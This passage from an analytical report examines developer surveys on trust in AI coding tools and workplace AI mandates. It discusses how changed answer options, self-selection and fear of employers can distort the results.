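| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% combines the four answers that begin "I trust it", including the one limited to low-risk work. Someone who trusts a tool only when she can check it might well have answered "no" to a plain question about trusting its accuracy. Counting only the two groups who trust AI for many tasks gives 23%, lower than last year's figure. The apparent jump in trust therefore probably comes mostly from the new answer options, and the survey can't show whether trust rose or fell.

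The 2026 answers are more informative on their own. Nearly half of developers say their trust in AI depends on whether they can check the result, and junior developers in Brazil described the same rule in interviews. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% use AI to generate code in areas they already know, and only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. METR's early-2025 trial suggests that this caution can slow developers down, because AI slowed them most on the tasks they knew best. But engineers who use AI only on familiar code are also better able to catch its mistakes.

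Comparisons between years have other problems. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the 2026 survey changed both the question about using AI and the way of identifying professional developers. Respondents also choose to take part, and most hear about the survey through Stack Overflow. Many developers now visit the site less because they ask an AI tool instead, so the survey may reach fewer of the heaviest AI users each year.

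22% of respondents were happy at work and 33% were not, which Stack Overflow describes as worse than the year before. These figures don't show that AI mandates are to blame, because layoffs and a poor job market would produce the same answers. The headline results on AI cover how people use it and feel about it, not whether an employer requires it.

### Asking about mandates

It is still unclear how many engineers work under a mandate, partly because the number depends on what counts as one. At the Danish company that encouraged AI use without requiring it, a senior manager could truthfully answer that nobody had to use AI, while a lead engineer whose department was pressing people to reach level 4 of its AI maturity model could truthfully answer that he had to. A survey would record a disagreement, though both were describing the same policy. Questions about specific practices, such as whether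 performance reviews cover AI use or whether anyone has been penalized for using it too little, would be less ambiguous.

Pressure to use AI seems to be common with or without a formal rule. *Many developers are using AI just to show off to their boss* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most developers fear losing their jobs if they don't use AI, and this fear can work like an unwritten mandate. The fear has a basis, since a Stanford report found that a third of organisations surveyed expected AI-related staff cuts in the coming year, according to the Washington Post.

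The same newspaper article, quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026), describes employers that require a set number of tokens or hours on AI platforms. Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford University, who co-wrote a study of how employees respond, told the newspaper that mandates may raise productivity at first, but that over the medium to long term employees tend to feel devalued and disengaged, and then find ways to meet the requirement without thinking. The study covers employees in general, but this unthinking compliance resembles the quota-filling at the Chinese medical-device company. Karunakaran found that people adopt the tools more readily when employers present them as a way to build skills and careers.

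More than half of employees told Gallup and the non-profit Jobs for the Future that they have less say than they would like in the adoption of new technology at work, according to Slashdot's extract. The question covered all technology and all jobs, so the result doesn't measure how many engineers oppose an AI mandate.

More senior employees seem to welcome AI more. *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) summarises Glassdoor's analysis of how employees mention AI when they review their employers. People at director level and above were the most positive, and software engineers were also more positive than negative, though less so. Leaders who issue mandates may therefore overestimate how much their staff like the tools, but the reviews do not show engineers to be hostile to AI overall. The reviewers chose to write about AI, so they may not be representative, and someone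 who praises the tools may still resent a quota for using them.

Engineers can also have good reasons not to answer honestly, especially if their employer runs the survey. Suppose two companies each have 100 engineers, and at both of them 50 find the AI tools useful. The first leaves AI use to choice, so everyone answers truthfully and the survey shows 50% satisfied. The second ties AI use to performance reviews, so 20 of the other 50 say they like the tools because it feels safer, and the survey shows 70%. An executive comparing the two would conclude that the mandate had raised satisfaction. Stricter mandates are likely to make this error larger, so surveys are least reliable where the question of harm is most pressing.

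Fear can also lead employees to understate their AI use. A team led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem ran experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report, knowing whether the employee had used AI. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, reports that supervisors trusted 68% of employees who had not used AI and 24% of those who had, even at workplaces that encouraged it. An engineer might therefore praise AI in a company survey but play down its part in her pull request. The company can check the pull request against its tool logs, but it has to ask her whether she finds the tools useful, preferably through an outsider who promises anonymity.
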